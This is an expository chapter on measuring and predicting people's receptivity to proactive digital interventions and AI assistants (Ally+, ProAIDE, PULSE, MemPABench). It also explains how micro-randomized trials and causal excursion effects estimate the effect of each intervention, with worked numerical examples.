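A prediction of receptivity made before the choice doesn't cause this problem. The system can use it as a tailoring variable.

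### Measuring and predicting receptivity

Nahum-Shani and colleagues define receptivity as the ability to receive, process and use support, but a phone mostly records whether people receive it. Künzler and colleagues studied Ally, a chatbot that encourages people to walk more. After each message that opened a conversation, they recorded whether the person replied within ten minutes (a "just-in-time response"), how long any reply took, and whether the person sent at least two replies within the ten minutes ("conversation engagement"). A trial protocol for the same app, *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App*, used only two measures, whether people responded and how quickly.

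The ten-minute limit comes from research in which people viewed more than 60% of their notifications within that time and left the rest for much longer. Künzler and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may seem arbitrary. Help with a cigarette craving may be useful for only a few minutes, while advice on long-term habits could wait a couple of days.

One study followed 189 customers of a Swiss health insurer for six weeks. Participants received two or three opening messages a day, 13,942 in total. They replied to 74% of these at some point, but to only 22% within ten minutes, and they engaged in conversation after 17%. How receptive people appear therefore depends heavily on the measure. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers excluded the participants who replied least.

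Each conversation began with a plain greeting, and Ally sent the content only after a reply. This design helps researchers separate the timing of a message from its content. But Künzler and colleagues therefore measured people's readiness to start a conversation, before they had seen any support to process or use. In the student's case, a measure based on replies would miss someone who reads "Did you record who has a job?" in a notification and fixes the sentence without opening the notification.

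People were more likely to reply in time when they had just been using their phone. Among iPhone users, being on Wi-Fi and walking (rather than keeping still) also predicted more replies. A fully charged battery predicted fewer, probably because the phone had been lying on a charger. Most of these signals suggest that the phone is within reach, so they probably predict whether people will notice a message better than whether they want it. A student typing on a laptop will notice almost anything on the screen, so a writing assistant would need other signals, such as a half-finished sentence, to judge whether the student wants a message.

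Künzler and colleagues speculate that being receptive helped participants reach their step goals, and that success then made them more receptive. That may be right, but motivated people could also both walk more and reply more. Observing who replies isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Acting on the prediction

Mishra and colleagues then tested an app that acted on such predictions. For three weeks, 83 iPhone users received messages from a new version of the app, Ally+, which randomly chose how to time each message. It could send the message at a random time or follow a "static" model trained on data from the earlier study. From the eighth day, it could also follow an "adaptive" model, which combined a general model with one trained on the participant's own replies. If a model classified the moment as bad, the app tried again every five minutes for half an hour.

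| | Random time | Static model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 1,091 | 691 | 241 |
| Reply within ten minutes | 28.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| Reply at any time | 65.6% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| Conversation engagement | 26.8% | 36.1% | 29.8% |

The static model raised the rate of timely replies by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 16.4), a relative increase of 38%. The adaptive model's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. The adaptive model had less opportunity to show an effect, because a software bug kept it switched off for the first weeks of data collection and only 61 people received a message from it. Its rate of conversation engagement rose by about 1.6 points a day, which suggests it was learning.

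The comparison probably exaggerates the static model's advantage. When a model found no good moment within half an hour, the app sent the message anyway, and Mishra and colleagues counted it as sent at a random time. They argue that half an hour after a random time is still a random time. But the model had repeatedly classified moments in that half hour as bad, so the random group contains extra messages sent at apparently bad moments. The app was supposed to choose random timing and the static model equally often, yet the random group ended up with 400 more messages. If 200 messages moved from the static group to the random group in this way, and people replied in time to 20% of them, moving them back would give about 35% for the static model and 30% for random timing, a gain of 5 points instead of 11.

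The published design of Ally+ had no separate availability check, so a message could reach someone who was driving. The phone could detect that it was in a vehicle, but the models used this only as one input among several, and random timing did not use it at all.

Neither study shows that acting on predicted receptivity made anyone walk more. Mishra and colleagues measured replies and did not test the effect on step counts. They cite an earlier result in which Ally users walked 438 more steps a day than before the programme began, but that result is for the whole app, not the timing of its messages. Even the effect on replies isn't consistent across studies. Both teams discuss an earlier trial of a stress-management app in which 77 participants responded about as often to daily notifications as to ones timed with sensors.

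### A coding assistant in daily use

The five-day field study *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* measured something similar for an AI assistant. Its researchers added a feature called ProAIDE to a JetBrains code editor. ProAIDE offered to suggest improvements after a commit (when the programmer records a finished set of changes), after an unclear request to the AI, and after the programmer rejected an edit the AI had proposed.

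Programmers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear request and 31% of the 39 that followed a rejected edit. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers after a rejected edit, and one participant compared them to advertising. The pattern fits research on ordinary notifications. Mishra and colleagues cite a study of more than 680,000 people in which delaying notifications until a break in activity cut response times by up to 49%.

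A rejected edit usually means the programmer wanted something the AI failed to provide. So need was probably high when receptivity was lowest, and a system that considered only one of the two would misjudge the situation.

Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not randomize it and the offers differed in other ways. After a commit, ProAIDE's offer to review the changes appeared in a corner of the screen, while its other offers appeared next to the cursor, where they are harder to ignore.

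Engagement was also a poor guide to quality. Of the 15 programmers who completed the final survey, 66% said that the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated them as reliable. Programmers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a code suggestion in chats that ProAIDE started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. The researchers interpret this as a sign of efficiency, but ProAIDE's chats also contained more ready-made patches, which are quicker to judge, and programmers may have decided less carefully. The researchers did not measure whether the code improved.

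### Wanting support and being free to use it

A person who ignores an offer may not want help or may be too busy to use it, and a reply rate doesn't show which. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict desire for help and availability separately. They used data from 50 cancer survivors who had answered short surveys three times a day for five weeks. Each survey invited a brief diary entry and asked, among other things, whether the person wanted to change how they felt and whether they were available for an intervention.

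Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted both answers for each of 4,112 completed surveys. It could query the phone's earlier records of movement, location, screen use and sleep, compare them with the person's usual behaviour, and look up the person's previous answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of yes answers and the share of no answers that the model got right, for which guessing would score 0.5.

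| Answer to predict | Without the current diary entry | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to change how they feel | 0.651 | 0.743 |
| Available for an intervention | 0.713 | 0.722 |

The diary entry helped a lot in predicting what people wanted, but hardly at all in predicting whether they were free. This may be because people write about their feelings in a diary, while their movements and phone use are better evidence of how busy they are. Time of day and recent movement were not enough to predict availability, since a model that used only these scored 0.540. But some of PULSE's accuracy may come from looking up previous answers, if some people usually say that they are free.

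Wang and colleagues use "availability" to mean a person's own judgement of whether they could engage, which is closer to receptivity as usually defined. An assistant would still have to check separately whether a message was safe and permitted.

The accuracy is useful but modest. If a person is free half the time and the system correctly identifies 71% of both free and busy moments, 29% of its messages will reach someone who is busy. Each prediction also took 30 to 90 seconds and about 92,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Predicting whether the student was free at each of the session's 24 decision points would take about 2.2 million tokens.

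### Remembering how a user wants to be helped

Receptivity also differs between people in lasting ways, which an assistant could remember from one session to the next. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents do this. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users based on television characters. Each has 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how often it should get in touch unprompted and whether it should confirm before acting. Some preferences differ between work and personal life. The users never state their preferences directly, so the agent has to infer them from how the users react to what it does, over 99 sessions that cover four months of simulated time.

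Choosing settings at random would be right 45% of the time. Agents without memory chose correctly 50% of the time, and so did agents with three systems that store past conversations and search them when needed. Agents that kept a running file of notes reached 59%. When the researchers told the agents the right setting, they chose it 99% of the time, so the main difficulty was getting the preference to the model.

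In one case, a simulated user objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. When a similar decision came up later, a search-based system retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and the agent again chose a high level of unprompted contact. In a sample of 334 decisions with the search-based systems, the relevant preference reached the model only 7 times.

Agents with the notes file tended to apply a preference from one context to another. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, these agents got both right 14% of the time, compared with 22% for agents with no memory. An assistant might similarly learn that the student likes blunt challenges to coursework and then start challenging the student's emails to friends. Four simulated users are too few to show how often this would happen with real people, but the retrieval failure doesn't depend much on who the users are.

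### What clicks leave out

Unwanted messages can lead people to ignore or mute an assistant, so past interruptions affect future receptivity. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, point out that early mistakes are especially harmful, and that an assistant has to start with little information about the user. They first train an assistant on 1,000 simulated people, then adjust it to each real user's feedback. In a test with 34 people, satisfaction and trust rose as the assistant adapted, although participants were responding to scenarios, not to interruptions of their own work.

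The effect of past interruptions is hard to isolate in field data. In the Ally+ study, timely replies to randomly timed messages fell over the three weeks, while timely replies to the static model's messages held roughly steady. As the novelty faded, people may have kept replying when it was convenient and stopped when it wasn't. This explanation is more likely than weariness from bad timing, which should have affected replies to both kinds of message because the same people received both.

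Dropout can also hide the harm done by unwanted offers. ProAIDE's engagement rates stayed stable over five days, while the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. Some programmers may have stopped for unrelated reasons, but if those who disliked the offers left first, the rate among the rest would look stable even as the feature drove people away.

A policy that learns from clicks also gets no data from moments when it stayed silent. Suppose the student would welcome half of all evening messages. If the assistant tries two, there is a 25% chance that the student will ignore both. If it then concludes that evenings are bad and stops sending messages in the evening, it will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. It could instead send messages at a random tenth of evening decision points. With 24 such points a week, it would gain two or three observations a week and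 send about one unwanted message. Ally+ had this protection because its adaptive model learned from replies to all messages, including the randomly timed ones.

The ProAIDE researchers suggest that engagement and dismissal could serve as rewards for training an assistant when to interrupt. If an opened offer scored 1, a dismissed offer −1, and an ignored offer or silence 0, offers after an unclear request would average 0.46 − 0.23 = 0.23, and offers after a rejected edit 0.31 − 0.62 = −0.31. The assistant would learn to speak after unclear requests and stay silent after rejected edits. That might spare programmers some annoyance, but it would also withhold help when they probably needed it. The positive score would not show that offers after unclear requests helped, because nobody recorded what programmers did after such requests when no offer appeared.

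Surveys have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues could check PULSE's predictions only when people had completed a survey, and people with time for a survey are more likely to have time for an intervention. The moments when people don't answer may matter most to a proactive system. King, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* that without responses, researchers have little or no ground truth to compare with their sensor data.

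Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies record outcomes whether or not the person answers. This is hard for a health app that depends on people reporting how they feel, but easier for a writing assistant. After every decision point, the assistant can check whether the student's draft has grown or a faulty sentence has changed, even if it sent nothing or the student ignored its message.

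## Measuring each intervention with micro-randomized trials

Checking the student's draft after every decision point isn't enough to show whether the assistant's messages help, because an assistant with a sensible rule speaks mostly when things are going badly. Researchers can separate a message's effect from the circumstances that prompted it by randomizing some of the assistant's choices to speak or stay silent. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed an experiment that randomizes this choice at every decision point, and the design has become a common way to develop JITAIs.

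### Randomizing at every decision point

Suppose the student's assistant takes part in a *micro-randomized trial* (MRT), and for now it can only speak or stay silent. At minute 35 it reaches a decision point and checks whether the student is available. If not, it sends nothing and records that the student was unavailable. If the student is available, it looks up the probability of speaking that the researchers have fixed for this situation, say 0.8 if the student seems stuck and 0.2 if the student is working steadily. It then chooses at random whether to speak, using that probability, and stores the student's state, the probability and the choice. Ten minutes later it records the proximal outcome. It repeats these steps at every decision point until the trial ends.

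The assistant has to store the probability because the analysis will divide by it. The probability must also lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the assistant never speaks in the middle of a paragraph, the trial can't measure the effect of a message there.

An ordinary randomized trial assigns each person once. For example, half of 200 students might write with the assistant for a term and half without it, and the difference in their final reports would show whether the assistant as a whole helped. Klasnja and colleagues point out that such a trial is poorly suited to showing which parts of the assistant work, or when. Chance didn't decide when students in the assistant group received messages. Testing whether messages at stuck moments led to progress would therefore be open to confounding, as in any observational study.

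In an MRT, each student has some moments with a message and some without. Researchers can therefore compare a student with themselves as well as with other students, which greatly reduces the number of people they need. They can also test several components at once by randomizing each separately. HeartSteps, a walking app, is the standard example of an MRT. Its plan included five possible activity suggestions during the day and a 50% chance each evening of a prompt to plan the next day's exercise.

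Randomizing once is still the right choice for judging a whole product, or a component that researchers can't switch on and off, such as a training session at the start of term. The two designs also work well in sequence. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* is a protocol for studying an app that helps middle-aged and older adults with chronic pain. It begins with a four-week trial of the app with and without its JITAIs, mainly to find out how often the decision rules fire and how often people engage. The researchers will use these rates to set the initial probabilities for a 12-week MRT.

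### The causal excursion effect

The quantity that researchers estimate from an MRT is the *causal excursion effect*. Its definition needs five symbols for decision point t:

- H_t is the history, meaning everything recorded about the student before the choice, including earlier choices and outcomes.
- I_t is availability, 1 if the student is available and 0 if not.
- A_t is the treatment, 1 if the assistant speaks and 0 if it stays silent.
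- Y_{t+1} is the proximal outcome that follows.
- S_t is a moderator, a piece of the history that might change the effect, such as whether the student is stuck.

Each moment has two potential outcomes, one that would follow a message and one that would follow silence. Nobody ever observes both. Writing Ā_{t−1} for all the choices made before t, the effect is

β(t, s) = E[ Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 1) − Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 0) | I_t = 1, S_t = s ].

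In words, this is the average difference that speaking would make at decision point t, among people who are available then and whose moderator has the value s. Researchers can also leave S_t empty, which gives one average over all available moments. Because the choice is random given the history, moments with the same history are comparable whether or not the assistant spoke, and

β(t, s) = E[ E(Y_{t+1} | A_t = 1, I_t = 1, H_t) − E(Y_{t+1} | A_t = 0, I_t = 1, H_t) | I_t = 1, S_t = s ].

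The inner difference compares speaking with silence after the same history. The outer average combines these differences across the histories that occurred in the trial.

The outer average is taken over earlier choices made by the trial's own policy, so the effect depends on that policy. Suppose that a message raises the chance of progress by 0.20 if the assistant was silent at the previous decision point, but only by 0.05 if it spoke. In a trial that sends messages with probability 0.2, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17. In a trial that sends them with probability 0.8, it is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. Both figures are correct, but the first would overestimate the effect for an assistant that speaks often.

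An "excursion" is a one-off departure from the trial's policy. The sign of the excursion effect indicates whether sending messages more or less often than the trial did in a given situation would improve the proximal outcome. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) stresses that the effect does not compare always sending a message with never sending one. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of effect for mobile health and recommends always reporting the treatment probabilities alongside it.

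### Stuck moments and steady moments

A small example shows why the probabilities of speaking matter. The trial covers 100 moments when the student is stuck and 100 when the student is working steadily, all with the student available. The assistant speaks with probability 0.8 at stuck moments and 0.2 at steady ones. At stuck moments, the success rate is 0.4 after a message and 0.2 after silence. At steady moments, it is 0.6 after a message and 0.7 after silence. If every count equals its expected value, the data look like this.

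| State | Choice | Moments | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Speaks | 80 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Stuck | Silent | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Steady | Speaks | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Steady | Silent | 80 | 56 | 0.7 |

The assistant spoke 100 times, with 44 successes, and stayed silent 100 times, with 60 successes. The raw success rate was therefore 16 percentage points lower when it spoke. This difference reflects the effect of being stuck as well as any effect of the messages, because the assistant sent 80 of its 100 messages when the student was stuck, and a stuck student is less likely to succeed whatever the assistant does.

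The comparison within each state is fair because the assistant was equally likely to speak at every moment in that state. Speaking changes the success rate by +0.20 at stuck moments and by −0.10 at steady ones. Each state accounts for half of the moments, so the average effect is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.05. Speaking helps on average, but the average alone doesn't show that it does harm at steady moments.

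The moderator is therefore more useful to a designer than the average effect. If earlier choices don't affect later moments, an assistant that always speaks would have a success rate of 0.50, one that never speaks 0.45, and one that speaks only at stuck moments 0.55. Real choices do affect later moments, so finding the best policy is harder than estimating these effects.

### What the weights do and what the centering does

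With one yes-or-no state, a researcher can split the data by hand. Real histories include the time of day, the length of the draft, every earlier message and much else, so there are far too many combinations for that. Boruvka and colleagues solved the problem with *weighted and centered least squares*. For an outcome measured at the next decision point, it chooses the numbers α and β that minimize the following sum over all people and decision points:

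Σ I_t · W_t · [ Y_{t+1} − g(H_t)ᵀα − (A_t − p̃_t) · f(S_t)ᵀβ ]²

Here g(H_t)ᵀα is a rough prediction of the outcome from the history, and f(S_t)ᵀβ is the effect of speaking, which may depend on the moderator. I_t removes the moments when the student was unavailable. The weight W_t and the centering, which subtracts p̃_t from A_t, both use a reference probability of speaking, p̃_t. The researcher picks p̃_t, which may depend only on the moderators in S_t.

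The weight is the reference probability of the choice the assistant made, divided by the probability that the trial gave that choice:

W_t = p̃_t(A_t | S_t) / p_t(A_t | H_t).

With a reference probability of 0.5, a message at a stuck moment in the example gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, because such messages were common, and silence gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. At steady moments the two weights are swapped. After weighting, each of the four rows of the table counts as 50 moments, as if the assistant had been equally likely to speak or stay silent at every moment. The success rate is then (50 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.6)/100 = 0.50 after speaking and (50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.7)/100 = 0.45 after silence, and the difference is the correct +0.05.

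An ordinary regression that controls for the student's state would also give +0.05 in this example, but only by luck. It gives each state an influence proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for both states here. If the assistant had instead spoken with probability 0.5 at steady moments, their influence would rise to 0.25 and the regression would give an average effect of about +0.02, even though nothing about the student or the messages had changed. The weighted estimate would still be +0.05.

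Centering protects the estimate against a bad prediction of the outcome. Suppose a researcher wants separate effects for stuck and steady moments but uses the same prediction for both. Without centering, even the weighted regression uses 0.45, the average success rate after silence, as the baseline in both states. Subtracting this baseline from the success rates after a message, 0.4 at stuck moments and 0.6 at steady ones, gives effects of −0.05 and +0.15, both with the wrong sign. With centering, the treatment term is +0.5 for a message and −0.5 for silence, so an error in the prediction pushes the estimate equally in both directions and cancels out. The same model then gives +0.20 at stuck moments and −0.10 at steady ones.

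A poor prediction of a student's progress makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This is useful because nobody can predict progress well from hundreds of variables. However, the method relies on knowing the randomization probabilities, which the researchers set themselves in an MRT.

Boruvka and colleagues checked these properties by simulating trials with 30 people and 30 decision points each. The true average effect was −0.20, and the treatment probability depended on a moderator that the analysis left out of its model of the treatment effect. Ordinary regression estimated the effect as −0.17 when the moderator was weak and −0.10 when it was strong. With the strong moderator, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, or 57% with a common adjustment for correlation between a person's successive outcomes. Weighted and centered least squares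 gave −0.20 throughout, and its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Its estimates varied slightly more from one simulated trial to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.07.

Researchers can run the method in standard regression software. They should fit the model as if each person's repeated outcomes were independent, because assuming a correlation pattern can introduce bias, and then use standard errors that allow for the correlation. Boruvka and colleagues also apply a correction when a trial has 50 people or fewer. If the trial uses the same probability throughout, researchers can set p̃_t to that probability, which makes all the weights equal 1 and leaves only the centering.

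### What happened in HeartSteps

HeartSteps was a trial of this simpler kind. For six weeks, 44 adults used a phone app and an activity tracker. The app could send a suggestion up to five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, which gives 210 decision points per person. At each one, if the person was available, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. People counted as unavailable if they were driving, were already walking or had snoozed the app. Half of the suggestions were to go for a walk and half were "anti-sedentary", such as standing up to stretch. The proximal outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, which averaged 253 without a suggestion.

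| Compared with no suggestion | Average over the trial | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Any suggestion | +14% (35 steps, p = 0.06) | +66% (167 steps) |
| Walking suggestion | +24% (59 steps, p = 0.02) | +107% (271 steps) |
| Anti-sedentary suggestion | No detectable effect | |

The tutorial *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), which analyses data from 37 of the participants, estimates the effect of any suggestion at 66% on the first day and 16% by the middle of the trial. If the effect kept falling at that rate, it would have disappeared after about four weeks. The overall figure of 14% therefore applies to a six-week trial, and a longer trial might well have found a smaller effect.

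The average effect is also small in absolute terms. Thirty-five steps take about 20 seconds. Someone who was always available would get three suggestions a day on average, which would add about 105 steps towards a goal of 10,000. The gain would be smaller if people walked less later because they had already been out.

The difference between the two kinds of suggestion is more useful to a designer than the overall average because it identifies something to change. Anti-sedentary suggestions may still work, since a step counter hardly registers a person standing up and stretching as the app asked. In a later trial of tailored texts for people in cardiac rehabilitation, walking messages also tended to do better than anti-sedentary ones, though not consistently.

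The decline may have occurred because the novelty wore off or because people grew tired of the messages. Klasnja and colleagues had also warned, before the trial, that the set of available moments could change. People for whom the app works may often be walking when a decision point arrives, and people who find it annoying may keep snoozing it. Both groups then drop out of the comparison, so the effect in week six may concern different people and moments from the effect in week one. They therefore recommend estimating the effect separately over time and analysing what predicts availability.

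### Several intervention types at once

An AI assistant has four intervention types, not two. Lin and Qian (2025), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments*, extended the causal excursion effect and the estimator to any number of them. Silence serves as the reference, numbered 0, and each of the other types k has its own effect:

β_k(t, s) = E[ Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, k) − Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 0) | I_t = 1, S_t = s ].

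If answering raises the chance of progress by 0.12 over silence and asking raises it by 0.08, answering beats asking by 0.04. The estimator has one centered term for each type of intervention. Each term is an indicator, equal to 1 if the assistant used that type and 0 otherwise, minus the reference probability of that type. The weight is still the reference probability of what the assistant did divided by the actual probability of doing it.

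Health researchers already run such trials. A trial of MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, randomized participants among seven options: no message and six kinds of message that differed in length and in the response requested. The MARS trial compared no prompt, a prompt for a brief coping strategy, and a prompt for a more effortful one.

An intervention can be compared with another message instead of with silence. BASICS-Mobile, an app for college students who smoked and drank heavily, sent either a mindfulness message or general health information, and Boruvka and colleagues used it to illustrate this kind of comparison. Because both messages interrupt, comparing them isolates the effect of the mindfulness content, while a comparison with silence measures the content and the interruption together. A trial of the student's assistant would ideally include both a neutral message and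 silence, since a challenge could have excellent content and still do harm by breaking the student's concentration.

Each added intervention type leaves fewer decision points for each option. With 1,000 available decision points and two equally likely options, each option gets 500. If silence has a probability of 0.4 and the other three types 0.2 each, answering and asking get 200 each, and comparing them with the same precision takes 2.5 times as many decision points. Two helpful types will also usually differ less from each other than either does from silence. If the difference is half as large, the required number rises by another factor of four, to ten times the original. Klasnja and colleagues suggest assigning half of the total probability to sending no message and dividing the other half among the versions of the message. This keeps the comparison between sending a message and sending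 none precise, but makes comparisons between versions less precise.

### Outcomes that are either yes or no

The student either makes progress or doesn't, and many health trials have outcomes of this kind. Researchers can still estimate a difference between two probabilities, as in the stuck and steady example. Lin and Qian's 2026 paper instead compares them as a ratio, on a logarithmic scale:

β_k(t, s) = log( E[ Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, k) | I_t = 1, S_t = s ] / E[ Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 0) | I_t = 1, S_t = s ] ).

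A value of 0 means no effect, and a value of 0.69 means the intervention doubles the chance of success. Their estimator uses the same weights and centering, but the effect multiplies the predicted probability instead of adding to it.

Researchers need to take care when averaging ratios. In the example, speaking multiplies the success rate by 2 at stuck moments (0.4/0.2) and by 0.86 at steady ones (0.6/0.7). Averaging these ratios on the logarithmic scale gives a factor of 1.31, but the overall success rate rises from 0.45 to 0.50, a factor of 1.11. Only the second factor measures the increase in successes a designer can expect overall. An estimate with S_t left empty targets this factor.

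The choice of outcome deserves more thought than the choice of scale. In a trial of Drink Less, an app for reducing harmful drinking, the main outcome was whether people opened the app after a notification. Randomization lets researchers reliably estimate the notification's effect on opening the app, but that outcome measures receptivity, not whether people drank less.

### How many people and how many moments

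Klasnja and colleagues calculated that HeartSteps would need 43 participants to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, assuming people were available half the time. If they were available 70% of the time, 33 participants would be enough. An ordinary trial with one outcome per person would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, though it would measure a different effect.

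A simple approximation shows where the savings come from. If the effect is constant over time, the number of people needed is about

n ≈ 7.85 / (T · τ · p(1 − p) · d²),

where T is the number of decision points per person, τ is the share at which the person is available, p is the probability of a message and d is the effect in standard deviations. The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate. For ten two-hour sessions with the student's assistant, T is 240. Suppose students are available 80% of the time and the assistant speaks with probability 0.5. An average effect of +0.05 on an outcome that succeeds about half the time is 0.10 standard deviations, so the trial needs about 17 students, or a few more after a correction for small samples.

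The same formula gives a sample size of about 31 people for HeartSteps as Klasnja and colleagues planned it, with a message probability of 0.4 and 50% availability. Their figure of 43 is higher partly because they wanted to detect an effect that changes over time, which they assumed would start at zero and peak halfway through the study. In the trial the effect was largest at the start, so they had based the sample size on a wrong assumption about how it would change.

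For trials with several types of intervention, Lin and Qian derived formulas that let researchers specify the comparison they care about, such as whether asking and answering differ, or whether either works better than silence. Researchers still have to guess how large each effect is and how it changes over time. In simulations, only some wrong guesses reduced the trial's power.

These small numbers apply only to average effects, not to moderators. If the student is stuck at half of the decision points and steady at the other half, detecting a difference of 0.05 between the effects in the two states takes four times as many decision points as detecting an average effect of 0.05. In the two-hour session described earlier, the student was stuck at only 4 of the 24 decision points, which raises the factor to about seven and the number of students needed from 17 to more than 120. The difference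 of 0.30 in the worked example would be easy to detect, but few real moderators are likely to be that strong. A designer will also want to test a dozen moderators, and with that many tests, some will look important by chance.

Failing to find a moderator is therefore weak evidence that one intervention type suits everybody. The cardiac rehabilitation trial found that tailored texts increased activity in the early phase, but features of the texts and the participants did not explain the effect. There may have been no differences, or the trial may have been too small to detect them.

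### Effects that arrive later

In the student's session, the assistant makes a choice every five minutes but measures progress over the ten minutes after each choice. A message at minute 40 can therefore influence the outcome recorded for the choice at minute 35, so the researcher has to decide what to count as the effect of the earlier choice.

Boruvka and colleagues' *lag-k effect* compares the outcome k decision points after speaking with the outcome k decision points after staying silent, with the choices in between made at the trial's usual probabilities. Lin and Qian instead define the effect with silence after the first choice, which isolates a single message but uses only the moments followed by silence. If the assistant speaks with probability 0.5, half of the moments qualify for a ten-minute outcome, which has one decision point in between. A one-hour outcome has eleven, so only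 about one moment in 2,000 would qualify.

Longer delays matter because people can use help long after they receive it. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores a lunchtime suggestion to walk to a salad bar, then remembers it the next day and goes without a prompt. Researchers call this *carryover*. An MRT doesn't require carryover to be absent, but carryover can make the proximal effect misleading. Suppose the assistant's first explanation of the difference between correlation and cause helps the student solve more such problems alone. When the student is stuck and the assistant stays silent, the success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35, while the rate after a message stays at 0.40. The measured effect of speaking falls from 0.20 to 0.05 because the student has learned something, but a designer might conclude that the student has grown tired of the assistant.

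To measure lasting effects, Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, replaces the proximal outcome with one measured at the end of the trial. If D is the trial's policy, the effect of decision point t is

τ(t, s) = E[ Y(D, but speak at t if available) − Y(D, but stay silent at t) | S_t = s ].

The assistant follows the trial's policy at all times except t, so the effect includes everything the message causes.

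That includes burden. In one of Qian's examples, each message adds β to the final outcome, but each pair of consecutive messages subtracts α. The average effect of a message in the middle of the trial is then β − 2αp, where p is the probability that the assistant sends a message at any given time, including just before and just after this one. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the effect is 0.8 in a trial that sends messages with probability 0.2, and 0.2 in one that sends them with probability 0.8.

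The distal effect also includes the loss when a user mutes the assistant. Another of Qian's examples has two decision points. Suppose the first message adds 0.3 to the student's final score, a second would add 1, and the assistant would send the second with probability 0.5 if the student were available. If the first message makes the student 40 percentage points less likely to be available later, its total effect is 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If availability drops by 80 points, the total is −0.1, so the message does more harm than good even though it helped at the time.

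Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, with a measure of habit formation at the end of the study as the distal outcome. Suggestions early in the study had a larger effect on this outcome than later ones, although they were further from the final measurement. This fits the larger proximal effects at the start. It would also fit if early suggestions taught people to walk more without being prompted, in which case part of the decline in proximal effects would be good news. The evidence for that is thin, because the study lasted only six weeks and a few dozen people provide only a few dozen final outcomes. Adding decision points makes estimates of proximal effects more precise, but the precision of distal estimates depends mainly on the number of people.

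The standard analysis does, however, assume that there is no carryover between people. If the assistant explains the point about paid jobs to one student, who then tells a classmate, the classmate also does better at moments when the assistant stays silent. The comparison then understates the effect, and the researchers would need to model who talks to whom.

### When the outcome is missing

Randomization makes the moments with and without a message comparable only if researchers know what happened after each one. In health trials, this data is missing when people take off their trackers or skip questionnaires. HeartSteps treated missing step counts as zero. Yu and Qian (2024) criticize this practice in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* because it can bias the estimate.

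The bias can be large when a message affects whether the outcome is recorded. Suppose the student succeeds half the time whether or not the assistant speaks, but a message makes the student more likely to keep the document open, so the assistant fails to record the outcome after 10% of its messages and 30% of its silences. If the researchers count every missing outcome as a failure, the success rate is 45% after messages and 35% after silence, and useless messages appear to raise it by 10 percentage points.

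Yu and Qian's method uses two models, one for the probability that an outcome is recorded and one for the outcome. Recorded outcomes that were unlikely to be recorded count for more, because they stand in for similar outcomes that went missing, and the second model corrects the remaining imbalance. The estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning that in a large enough trial it is right if either model is right. The method still assumes that, given the student's history and the assistant's choice, whether an outcome is recorded doesn't depend on its value. A student who closes the laptop because the paragraph isn't working violates that assumption, and researchers can't tell from the recorded data how often this happens.

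The problem tends to grow with the length of a trial. HeartSteps II lasted a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from ten of the trial's participants, whom the researchers selected partly because less than 40% of their key measures were missing. As with ProAIDE, the people missing from such data may be the ones who found the messages unwelcome.

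## Randomizing an assistant's moves within a conversation

HeartSteps could send much the same suggestion to anyone who was free to take a walk. A conversational assistant writes most of its messages in response to what the user has just typed, and each message affects what the user types next. If the student defends the word "raises", the assistant will probably write about evidence. If the student gives in, it may offer to fix the sentence. The user therefore helps produce the treatment whose effect researchers want to measure. Silence also has a different meaning in a conversation, because a student who has just asked a question expects a reply, while nobody waits for a notification from a walking app.

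### What assigning a chatbot leaves open

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imagined experiment on political civility. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with a civil or an uncivil chatbot, then measure their attitudes to democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil chatbot and the same opening. The therapist steers the conversation towards civility, while the troll replies with an insult and the hostility escalates. The difference in attitudes after polite and hostile conversations would then partly reflect differences between people like the therapist and people like the troll, which probably existed before they talked to the chatbot.

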